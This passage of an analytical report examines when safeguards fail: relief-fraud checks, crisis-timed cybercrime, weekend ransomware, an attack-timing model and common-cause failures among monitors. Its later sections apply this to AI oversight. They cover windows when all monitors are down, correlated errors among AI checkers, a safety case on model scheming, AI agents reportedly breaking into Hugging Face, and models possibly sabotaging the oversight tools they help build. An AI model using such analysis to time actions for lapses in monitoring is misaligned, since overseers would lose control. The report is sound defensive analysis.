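Delay also harms people. A family without wages may be unable to pay the rent while officials verify its claim, and a business that closes in the meantime may never reopen. The Employee Retention Credit, a tax credit for employers who kept paying their staff, shows how late help can arrive. According to GAO, about 83 per cent of the refunds, some $235 billion, went out between 2022 and June 2025, well after unemployment had returned to its earlier level. Poor design and administrative trouble caused the delay, so this example cannot be used to estimate how much delay fraud checks would have added.

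There is reasonable evidence that checks reduce fraud. *Understanding crime in communities after disaster* (Frailing, 2016) reports that clear-cut fraud becomes rarer as benefits become harder to obtain. The SBA's figures also support this. Combined with its spending totals, they imply that likely fraud made up about 4 per cent of the money paid in the first wave of relief and about 1 per cent from 2021 onwards. In the two smaller programmes, which began in 2021 with stronger controls, the agency estimated fraud at 0.33 per cent for live venues and 0.75 per cent for restaurants.

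These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the checks worked. Venues and restaurants are easier to verify than a one-person business with no premises, and the agency was evaluating its own reforms. Honest people may also give up on a difficult form, and a fraud rate does not count them. Frailing therefore recommends verifying claims without long delays, for example by letting relief agencies compare their records by computer.

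PRAC's *Fraud Prevention Alert*, published in June 2025, describes a check of 662,000 randomly sampled identity records from people who had received loans or unemployment benefits. The committee asked the Social Security Administration whether each name, number and date of birth matched, and had the answers in less than a week. About 4 per cent of the records failed, from which PRAC estimated that the programmes had paid $79 billion to applicants with stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. If officials had run such a check in 2020, they could have paid about 96 per cent of applicants at once and spent their time on the rest.

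Some of the mismatches were innocent, such as first and last names in the wrong order, so the check would have delayed some honest applicants. The full set of successful applications was also about 100 times as large as the sample, and the test does not show how quickly the Social Security Administration could have checked them all. Still, the result weakens the claim that paying quickly left no time for verification. The slow part is often the legal agreement that lets one agency query another's records, which officials can sign before an emergency.

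The case for paying without full checks is strongest for the first weeks, when nobody knew how many firms would survive, and much weaker for the spring of 2021. Griffin also cites research that the PPP saved relatively few jobs for its cost, which makes the losses harder to justify by what the program achieved.

### What the government got back

Investigators have recovered little of the money lost to fraud, which weakens the case for paying first and checking afterwards. By May 2023 the states reported recovering $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, about 1 per cent of GAO's estimate of the fraud. An audit of $3.6 billion in established fraud found that states had recovered about 4 per cent (The Washington Times, 2025). In March 2026 a congressman citing Labor Department data put the figure at 5 per cent (The Washington Times, 2026). The same article describes banks that spotted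 fraudulent deposits but could not find anyone to take the money back, and feared being liable if they froze the accounts. Bloomberg Tax's *Labor Watchdog Finds $912 Million in Unpaid Unemployment Funds* shows that large sums remained at financial institutions long after the programmes had ended.

The SBA counted $30 billion in recoveries by 2023, but much of it may never have involved fraud, because the total included loans that borrowers repaid voluntarily and money that banks returned. Courts had found 2,532 defendants guilty of fraud in relief programmes by the end of 2024, while the SBA alone expected to refer 744,000 loans and grants to its inspector general. Congress has given prosecutors until 2030 to bring loan cases. In the summer of 2026, prosecutors took action against more than 160 defendants over about $245 million in intended losses.

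GAO recommends building checks into a programme's design rather than relying on self-certification alone. When payments must go out too quickly for full checks, agencies should review them soon afterwards, because the chance of recovering the money falls with time. Agencies have been slow to act on such advice. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2024) found that neither the SBA nor the Labor Department was effectively identifying all its overpayments, and GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) notes that many of GAO's more than 200 recommendations on fraud remain open.

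An AI company could face a similar choice if a crisis made its models urgently useful and its reviews too slow. Dropping a review for a week might be reasonable, but the attack window would stay open until somebody restored the review, and more people would learn of the gap in the meantime. The company would need to decide beforehand when the exception ends and who must end it. The damage would also be harder to repair than fraud, because a government can at least try to reclaim money, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen model weights.

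## Do cyberattackers choose moments when defenders are distracted?

Online fraudsters react to crises within days, and people in the UK reported far more cybercrime than usual in the first months of the pandemic. A crisis can increase cybercrime without weakening any safeguard, because it gives fraudsters a convincing story and sends more people online. Such an increase therefore doesn't show that intruders wait until defenders are away or busy. The evidence on that question consists mostly of official warnings, surveys by security companies and a few well-known cases, and is too limited to show how often attackers do this.

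### Cybercrime during the pandemic

Lallie, Shepherd and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Security in the Age of COVID-19*, collected 43 attacks from the first three months of 2020 that used the pandemic. Of the 43, 86 per cent involved phishing, which tricks people into giving away information or installing harmful software. The first attack came about a month after the first case in China, and later the researchers found three or four new ones on some days. The UK government announced a scheme to protect jobs on 17 April, and a scam that imitated it appeared two days later. Fraudsters also ran scams that didn't copy an announcement, sending emails about tax rebates before the March budget and a message promising a "goodwill" payment of £250 that no official had mentioned.

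The timeline shows how fast fraudsters work, but not whether they attacked more often than before. The researchers searched news stories, blogs and social media for attacks connected with the pandemic, and had no earlier period for comparison. Some fraudsters may have just changed the subject of emails they would have sent anyway. Lallie and colleagues note that spam about Michael Jackson's death was circulating within eight hours in 2009, and that event did not weaken anyone's defences.

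*Empty Streets, Busy Internet* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) examined reports to Action Fraud, the UK's national centre for reporting fraud and cybercrime. It used monthly totals since April 2017 to calculate the range in which each month's total should fall 95 per cent of the time if earlier patterns continued. Reported cybercrime was above that range from March to May 2020, and reported fraud was above it in May and June. Both then fell back. Online shopping and dating fraud rose steeply, while ticket fraud fell almost to zero because there was little to buy tickets for.

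Reports of cybercrime against organisations stayed within the expected range. This fits poorly with the idea that attackers seek out distracted defenders, because many companies had just sent their staff home and were improvising new ways of working. Kemp and colleagues suggest three explanations. Closed businesses may have offered fewer opportunities, the risk may have moved to employees using their own computers, or organisations may have failed to notice attacks. If they failed to notice, the lapse that helped the attackers also kept the attacks out of the statistics. Organisations reported a surge of online shopping fraud in June and July, which could mean they discovered some of it late.

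In *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime* (2022), Johnson and Nikolovska tested whether people's habits could explain the increase. They used data from January 2014 to August 2021, a period in which the UK imposed and lifted three national lockdowns. This let them check whether crime rose and fell with the restrictions, which is a stronger test than a single before-and-after comparison.

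| Average monthly reports | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping fraud | 3,912 | 7,859 |
| Hacking of personal accounts | 934 | 1,592 |
| Doorstep fraud | 469 | 397 |

Online crime had been growing for years, so these averages overstate the effect of the pandemic. Johnson and Nikolovska therefore removed the long-term trend and seasonal patterns. Online shopping fraud and hacking still increased in months when people travelled less, while doorstep fraud decreased. Shopping fraud also rose and fell with the value of online sales, but hacking did not clearly do so.

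The findings support a simple explanation for shopping fraud, which is that more people were buying things online. In terms of routine activity theory, there were more suitable targets. The researchers assumed that online guardianship had not changed but did not measure it, so weaker defences may have contributed to the rise in hacking. *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high* gives another reason for caution, because recorded cybercrime in Northern Ireland had been rising since 2015 and most of the changes during the pandemic did not match the lockdown dates. Johnson and Nikolovska consider those dates a crude measure, because the same rules restricted people's lives more at some times than at others.

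Counts of reported crime also depend on whether victims come forward. *Making the most of cybercrime and fraud crime report data* compares reports with a telephone survey of people in England and Wales. In the survey, computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, rose by an estimated 85 per cent from before the pandemic to the year ending March 2021. Reports of it to Action Fraud rose by only 16 per cent. The increases for fraud were much closer, at 24 and 28 per cent. The official reports may therefore have missed much of the growth in hacking. An American survey found no increase in victims, but Johnson and Nikolovska point out that its "pandemic" year ended in April 2020 and so fell mostly before the lockdowns.

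### Fake websites after a hurricane and an outage

Some researchers look for scams in preparation by counting newly registered web addresses. As Hurricane Florence approached the Carolinas in September 2018, people registered 13 storm-related addresses on Monday, 51 on Tuesday and 65 on Wednesday, according to CyberScoop's *State cybersecurity authorities issue warning over Hurricane Florence scams*. The storm made landfall that Friday.

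The count came from an information-sharing group for American state governments. The group's advisory, Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Expected to Leverage Major Storms for Fraud* (2018), notes that some of the addresses contained words such as "relief", "claims" and "funds", which could point to scams. But a charity or a law firm might choose the same words. The advisory described fraud as highly likely but did not count any actual cases.

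Another wave of registrations followed on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Kim, of the security firm Infoblox, and a co-author counted 194 addresses resembling CrowdStrike's over the next few days. They thought 60 were probably for phishing, 27 for other malicious purposes and 4 for spam. Another 57, or 29 per cent, were registered defensively to keep them from fraudsters, and the remaining 46 had no clear purpose. The full count of 194 was therefore about twice the number of suspected threats, which was 91.

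Akamai, another security company, reported more than 180 malicious addresses. Both companies sell protection against such sites, and they may have counted over different periods or applied different standards. The Center for Internet Security's *CrowdStrike Falcon Outage Exploited for Social Engineering* (2024) confirms that the threat was real. Its analysts saw websites posing as CrowdStrike support and described a harmful file disguised as a repair. However, several addresses on the centre's list of suspects read more like jokes or complaints than traps.

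On the day of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were using it for phishing. The alert, *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), is good evidence that such attacks took place, but it does not show how many there were or whether there were more than usual. Agencies also have good reason to warn early, before anyone can know whether the harm will be large.

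These counts do not show whether intruders attacked organisations while their security staff were busy with repairs. The fake sites targeted people who were looking for help. The outage may even have protected some organisations for a few hours, because computers that would not start were hard to break into.

### Ransomware at weekends and holidays

Ransomware locks a victim's files so attackers can demand payment to restore them. In August 2021 the FBI and CISA warned that criminals had launched serious ransomware attacks on holidays and weekends that year, when offices are normally closed. Attackers had hit the meat processor JBS over the Memorial Day weekend and the software company Kaseya just before the Fourth of July. The agencies added that they had no specific information about an attack on the coming Labor Day weekend (CISA, 2021).

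The US health department's cybersecurity centre (HC3) circulated the warning with figures from the FBI's complaint centre. According to HC3's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), complaints from January to July were up 62 per cent on the same months of 2020. This figure compares one year with another, so it doesn't show whether attacks were more common on holidays and weekends.

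Any claim that attackers prefer weekends or other non-working hours needs a comparison with chance. Saturday and Sunday make up 29 per cent of the week, and 76 per cent of all hours fall outside a 40-hour working week. If attackers struck at random, about three-quarters of their attacks would come outside working hours, so a security company could truthfully report that most attacks happen when the office is closed even if attackers ignored the time.

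Slower detection can also make randomly timed attacks look deliberately timed. Suppose attackers start equally often on every day of the week and need ten hours to lock a company's files. If staff notice intruders within two hours on weekdays but take twenty at weekends, only weekend attacks will succeed. Records of serious incidents will then contain only weekend attacks, even though no attacker chose the weekend. Researchers can avoid this error by including failed attempts, or by comparing the day intruders got in with the day they struck. Intruders who got in on all days of the week but repeatedly struck on Friday nights probably waited for that time.

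Surveys of victims mostly measure damage. TechRadar's *Weekend ransomware attacks might end up being more expensive* describes a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 security professionals by Cybereason, which sells ransomware protection. More than a third of those whose organisations had suffered an attack at a weekend or on a holiday said they lost more money as a result. This is plausible, since fewer people are available to respond, but it does not show that weekend attacks are more common. Respondents also had to guess what the same attack would have cost on a weekday.

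The best time to attack depends partly on whether the attack requires the victim to do something. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) found that companies received far more malware during working hours than outside them. Much of it works only if an employee opens it. The study also cites reports that attackers who exploit a software flaw directly prefer weekends, when they have a better chance of spreading through a network unnoticed.

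More recent data suggest that many ransomware attackers have a working week of their own. *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* (Paganini, 2026) describes an analysis of 16,699 posts over two years on the sites where about 200 groups name their victims. About 84 per cent of the posts went up between Monday and Friday, compared with the 71 per cent that an even spread would produce. But a group might break in on a Saturday and name the victim weeks later, so the dates of the posts are weak evidence against weekend attacks.

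Police reports could provide a better test. In *Ransomware*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022) studied 453 reports to the Dutch police, which include the date when the attackers locked the victim's files. They were studying the size of ransoms and losses, so they left out 13 attempts in which the attackers locked nothing, along with cases that involved private individuals or turned out not to be ransomware. A study of timing would need those failed attempts. It would also have to account for bias, since, as Meurs and colleagues acknowledge, victims who go to the police may differ from those who don't.

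Some ransomware groups probably prefer to attack during quiet periods, since the advantage is obvious and officials have repeatedly seen attacks at those times. It is unclear how strong this preference is and how much of the pattern comes from slower detection.

### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Ordinary days off can delay a response for much longer than a weekend if several institutions have to act together. On the evening of Thursday, 4 February 2016, thieves used the systems of Bangladesh's central bank to send 35 false payment orders, totaling about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the central bank's money. The New York bank paid out $101 million. Of that, $20 million went to Sri Lanka and was returned after banks handling the payment questioned it, and the other $81 million reached accounts in Manila.

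| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5 February | weekend | open | open |
| Saturday | weekend | weekend | weekend |
| Sunday | open | weekend | weekend |
| Monday | open | open | Lunar New Year holiday |
| Tuesday, 9 February | open | open | open |

Staff in Dhaka discovered the theft during their weekend and then could not reach New York during its weekend. Their request to stop the payments arrived in Manila over the holiday. Tuesday was the first working day shared by all three cities, and most of the money left the accounts that day. The Philippines returned about $15 million later that year.

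The thieves may well have chosen the date for this reason, though one case cannot show how common such planning is. No institution had a long break, but their days off came one after another, which caused the delay. New York did not release about 89 per cent of the money, and the loss would have been far larger if it had paid every order.

### When is it worth waiting?

A thief who can use a weakness today risks losing the chance by waiting, because the victim may fix it first. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Their attacker is usually a state that has found a way to exploit a weakness in a rival's computer system, either to spy or to cause damage. They call this capability a resource and describe the choice with three main ideas:

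- The **stakes**, *s*, are what the attacker could gain by using the resource now. The attacker knows the present stakes and how often higher or lower ones occur, but not when they will come.
- **Stealth**, *S*, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- **Persistence**, *P*, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker does not use it now.

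The attacker sets a threshold, *T*, and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least that high. *G*(*T*) is the average gain on those occasions, and *w* is a discount rate, which makes a gain next year worth a little less than the same gain today. The value of the resource, *V*, is then:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

The first half of the equation covers periods in which the stakes are high enough. The attacker collects the gain and keeps the resource with probability *S*. In the other periods, the attacker gains nothing and keeps it with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives:

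*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) ÷ [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with a die roll that sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. They set *w* at 0.9 and assume that using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If persistence is only 0.1, the weakness will probably be gone next year, so there is little point in waiting. An attacker who strikes at the first opportunity can expect a value of 3.66, compared with 2.68 for one who waits for a 4 or more. If persistence is 1, waiting for at least a 4 is better, with an expected value of 7.69 compared with 6.36 for striking at once.

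High stealth makes waiting less attractive, because an attacker who can use the same resource again loses little by using it today. With persistence at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Rare events with very large stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six throws are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and stealth is 0.4, the best threshold under the formula rises from 3 to 4. An attacker therefore gains more by waiting when an attack would probably use up the resource, when the weakness will last if left alone, and when a few future occasions matter far more than the rest.

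Under the model, ordinary criminals have much less reason to wait. Stolen card details are worth about the same from one month to the next, and when the stakes are constant, the best policy is to use the resource as soon and as often as possible. This fits the rapid stream of phishing during the pandemic, although many other theories also predict it.

Axelrod and Iliev also compared the model with past events. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four unknown software flaws and would have become less effective if anyone had found and fixed them, so its makers had good reason to use it quickly, and they did. China's halt to exports of rare-earth minerals in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a fishing captain, fits the model less well. China could have kept this power for years, but after the halt other countries began to develop their own supplies. The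 researchers concluded that China would have done better to wait, though they admitted that it is hard to second-guess a government. These examples illustrate the model more than they test it, since the researchers estimated stealth, persistence and the stakes after they knew what had happened.

The equation does not directly include defenders' distraction. Axelrod and Iliev say that stealth and persistence both depend on the target's vigilance, so distraction should temporarily increase stealth. But the model gives each resource a fixed level of stealth. It can explain why a state would wait for a war or a diplomatic crisis, when the stakes are high, but not why an attacker would wait for a holiday. To explain that, the model would have to let stealth change over time and assume that the attacker can see the change.

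Even so, the model shows why a record of few serious attacks can mislead defenders. If rivals are saving their best capabilities for an important moment, the attacks a target sees in normal times are a poor guide to what it would face in a crisis.

### Faster attacks and shorter windows

Attackers care about holidays partly because their work takes time, and AI could change this by speeding the work up. According to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026), Sophos, a security company that investigates break-ins and sells protection against them, found that generative AI had made phishing faster and more polished but had not transformed how attackers behave. However, its cases ended in October 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some of their activity fell on a weekend, but that alone does not show that they chose the time.

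Faster attackers have less need to wait for a weekend or holiday. Suppose an office has security staff from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays and nobody on watch at other times. The weekend leaves a gap of 62 hours, and each of the four weeknights leaves one of 14 hours. An attack that takes 20 hours fits only into the weekend, where it could begin during any of 42 hours. If the same attack takes two hours, it also fits into any weeknight, and the number of possible starting hours rises to 108, of which only 56 per cent are at the weekend. As attackers get faster, their attacks might therefore show less of a weekend pattern even as the danger grows.

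Still faster attacks could fit into gaps in the working day. OpenAI's responders have half an hour to judge a severe alert, which could be long enough for an attack on a weekday, when extra weekend staff would not help.

Automation could also let attacks continue outside the attackers' working hours. Posts on ransomware sites follow the schedule of people who take weekends off, but AI agents can run through the night and try many targets at once. An attacker who is always active may be able to exploit a safeguard's failure without predicting when it will happen.

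## Why do safeguards that look separate fail together?

Safeguards that look separate can fail together because they often depend on the same power, software, staff or design. An attacker who is always active needs only one moment when every safeguard is down. If safeguards failed independently, such moments would be extremely rare, because the chance of several failing at once would be the product of their separate chances. Reliability engineers for nuclear plants and other hazardous equipment have studied shared causes of failure since the 1970s. Their simplest model shows that even a small shared dependence can make simultaneous failures far more likely than coincidence alone would.

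### The beta-factor model

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several items to that fault. Suppose two sensors measure the pressure in the same pipe. If solids plug the opening that both sensors use, or one technician miscalibrates both, they fail together and the second sensor adds no protection.

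The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, puts a number on this. The parameter β is the fraction of an item's failures that come from a shared cause. If *n* safeguards are each unavailable for a fraction *q* of the time, the fraction of the time when all of them are down is roughly:

*Q* = [(1 − β)*q*]ⁿ + β*q*

The first term covers separate faults that happen to overlap, and the second covers failures with a shared cause. β is a fraction of failures, so applying it to time assumes that shared failures last as long as other failures.

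If a monitor, an on-call engineer and an access control are each unavailable 2 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are unavailable at once for 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, or about 4 minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's unavailable time comes from a cause that all three share (β = 0.1), that cause makes them all unavailable for 0.1 × 0.02 of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year.

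| β | All three down from a shared cause, per year | All three down by coincidence, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.2 minutes |
| 0.001 | 11 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 0.01 | 1.8 hours | 4.1 minutes |
| 0.1 | 17.5 hours | 3.1 minutes |
| 0.3 | 53 hours | 1.4 minutes |

With β at 0.1, adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would cut the time when all of them fail by coincidence to about three seconds a year, but it wouldn't reduce the 17.5 hours when they fail from a shared cause. Halving β would remove almost nine of those hours.

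β is hard to know, and engineers often estimate it from checklists. One checklist, in the international standard IEC 61508, has 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and testing, and gives values between 0.5 and 10 per cent. An older one, from 1987, gives values from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the standard's questions are ambiguous and that its scores seem arbitrary. The checklists also concern industrial equipment, so a β of 0.1 for AI oversight is an illustration rather than an estimate.

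### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard. Fleming's version also applied to identical items, whereas a monitor, an engineer and an access control have little in common. A power cut might stop the monitor and the access control but leave the engineer with a working phone, so 17.5 hours may be too high for such a mixed group. Nuclear engineers mostly use more detailed models, which distinguish failures of two items from failures of three or more. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work on estimating the parameters of one such model for American nuclear plants, where analysts still treat common-cause failures as important sources of risk.

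An annual average also doesn't show how long each window lasts. An average of 17.5 hours a year could mean three minutes every day or a full week once a decade. Only the week-long window would be long enough for an attacker who needs 20 hours.

How long a failure lasts depends partly on how often staff test the safeguard. A failure that stays hidden until the next test lasts on average half the interval between tests, or about two weeks if staff test monthly. More frequent tests shorten shared failures, but extra safeguards cannot. Anthropic's biological filters were off for almost a year on its contractor platforms, and routinely checking that they still blocked a harmless test message could have ended that window much sooner.

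Many engineers don't count cascades as common-cause failures. In a cascade, such as the collapse that Christiano described, the first failure causes the second. A company that plans only for shared causes could overlook cascades.

Engineers often model shared shocks as random events, and the most important thing this leaves out is the adversary. If all three safeguards are down together for 17.5 hours a year, someone who attacks at a random moment has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding them down. But an attacker who can see the failure will strike during it, and one who can cause it does not have to wait. The past frequency of accidents is a poor guide to the danger from an attacker who can cause failures. A list of what the safeguards share is more useful, because one action against anything on it could disable several safeguards.

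### Power and cloud services

In March 2026, damage to an underground cable cut the electricity on St. Croix and St. Thomas in the US Virgin Islands. Traffic at a local internet provider fell almost to zero and began to recover only after two and a half hours, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). A monitor in a distant data centre could have kept raising alerts, but an engineer on either island might not have received them.

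Companies that otherwise have little to do with each other can depend on the same cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet. In June 2025 an outage at Google Cloud affected ChatGPT, Claude and many other AI tools, according to VentureBeat's *Cloud collapse*. It also affected Google's identity service, which customers use to manage log-ins. For oversight, that can be worse than losing a monitor, since responders who cannot log in may be unable to stop anything. Later that year, faults at Amazon's cloud led to more than 315,000 reports of trouble from American users, and faults at Microsoft's led to nearly 96,000, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. These figures depend on how many people noticed a fault and chose to report it.

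Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and its outage on 18 November 2025 began with a protective feature that screens out bots. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that this feature used, according to Plushcap's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a summary of the company's own account. The file exceeded the software's limit, and the software failed across the network. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) dates the first failures to about 11:30 UTC and found that a large share of the services it monitored behind Cloudflare were returning errors within minutes. ChatGPT was one of the services that went down, Lawler reported in *Cloudflare explains Tuesday's outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT*. Traffic was flowing normally again by 14:30.

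Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected that an outage was an attack. Responders can also mistake an attack for another outage. Either mistake uses up time while the attack window is open.

### Three AI services at once

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, all had outages. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services were affected for 93 minutes.

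| Service | Start (Pacific time) | Length | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 6:25 a.m. | nearly 3 hours | infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 6:30 a.m. | 3 hours 37 minutes | outage at a Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | fix after 34 minutes, then further errors | routing error |

The 93 minutes from the start of OpenAI's fault to the end of Anthropic's overstate how long people had no working alternative. Reports of trouble with ChatGPT peaked at more than 37,000 and fell below 1,500 within about an hour, according to The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*.

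Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a common cause. One is plausible for Claude and Grok, because they failed within minutes of each other and Anthropic had agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of a Memphis data centre whose chips belong to SpaceXAI (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*). The price of Anthropic's access, which extends to a second site, is $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" but did not make clear which ones it meant (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). A common cause is less plausible for ChatGPT, which failed more than an hour later and whose outage OpenAI attributed to a routing error. Users who could not reach Claude or Grok might have overloaded ChatGPT, but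 that would be a cascade rather than a common cause, and a routing error does not suggest one.

A customer who looked only at brand names would have counted Claude and Grok as two independent services. The agreement between their owners was public, but contracts further down the supply chain, such as those with network or power companies, may not be.

These outages affected services to customers and are not evidence that oversight failed inside the companies. An attack window opens when AI agents keep running on one provider while their monitor depends on another that has failed. An outage that stops the agents along with their monitors doesn't create this danger, because the agents can do nothing while it lasts.

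### One faulty update

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which fraudsters quickly exploited, is also one of the clearest examples of a common-cause failure in software. CrowdStrike sells a security program, called a sensor, that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. The company regularly sends the sensor new instructions about what to look for. That morning, a flaw in CrowdStrike's checking tool let a faulty set of instructions through. When Windows computers loaded it, the sensor tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and the computers crashed. Many restarted and crashed again.

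The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet loaded it but did not repair the rest. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days later. The number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. Anthropic's contractor lapse, by contrast, was detected slowly but repaired on the same day.

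Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million devices. That was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, yet the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes. The danger therefore depends less on a supplier's share of all computers than on how many important organisations use the same product and whether they all receive its updates at once. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the faulty instructions were the root cause, and the common sensor with its simultaneous update was the coupling factor. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small group of machines first, the same mistake would have crashed only those.

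The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike failures both started in software that protects other systems. Such software spreads mistakes efficiently because it runs in many places, has extensive powers and needs frequent updates. Adding another protective product can therefore create a new risk while reducing an existing one.

### The same staff and the same decision

Rausand and Lundteigen's list of coupling factors includes shared maintenance staff and shared procedures as well as shared hardware. A company might have five monitors from five suppliers but send all their alerts to the same two engineers. If those engineers are ill, asleep or overloaded, the five monitors offer little more protection than one. A team that misunderstands a risk may also leave the same gap in every monitor.

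Managers can weaken several safeguards with one decision. In 2020, the Small Business Administration weakened more than one check by prioritizing fast payment. An AI company under pressure to release a model might shorten its tests, relax its agents' permissions and postpone an outside review in the same week. These three safeguards would look separate on an engineer's diagram, but they all depend on the same executives.

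*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of dependence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's case concerned scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm.

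The reviewers responded by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. The CrowdStrike update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change that had passed the ordinary controls caused the damage. The reviewers added that commercial incentives favour weaker oversight, which DeepMind had acknowledged, and that the published case described no governance structures to resist those incentives. DeepMind may have such structures internally. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case to make a real deployment decision.

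### AI models that make the same mistakes

A company can avoid relying on one supplier's AI by having a second model check the first. This helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

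Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, pairs of models did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

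Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on Helm. Models built on the same basic architecture agreed about 8 points more often. However, one model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. If that pattern continues, the best available models will be poor at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

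The researchers then used some models to judge other models' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

A third experiment, on job applications, shows how little protection extra models can add. Each simulated employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Shared error explains only part of the difference, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and good models should agree about them.

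The comparison with random guessing has a similar weakness. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. The study also cannot supply a β for oversight, because it measures how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If reviewers can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", two wrong reviewers must agree. A company needs to know how often the second reviewer errs when the first one does.

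AI monitors can also fail together. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, warns that current oversight methods depend on properties of AI systems that may not last.

### Copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues raise a more extreme version of the problem, in which a company runs thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weights. These copies could easily share a blind spot, while a thousand employees are unlikely to, because they differ in training, temperament and attention. The copies have different instructions and tasks, so they will not always fail at the same moment, but counting each one as a separate safeguard would be a serious mistake.

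The reviewers also describe a circular dependence. If AI systems help write the monitors, evaluations and logging software that will later oversee AI, a fault in the models can enter the oversight too. The fault might be an unintentional error that the model's successors also miss, or deliberate sabotage by a model with its own aims. The reviewers do not report that either has happened at DeepMind. They argue that a company cannot treat oversight as independent evidence of a model's safety if the same model helped build that oversight.

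AI can still help build safeguards. Human programmers make correlated mistakes too, and an AI system may find flaws that they miss. But somebody has to record which models contributed to which safeguards, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the safeguards have in common.

### The costs of diversity

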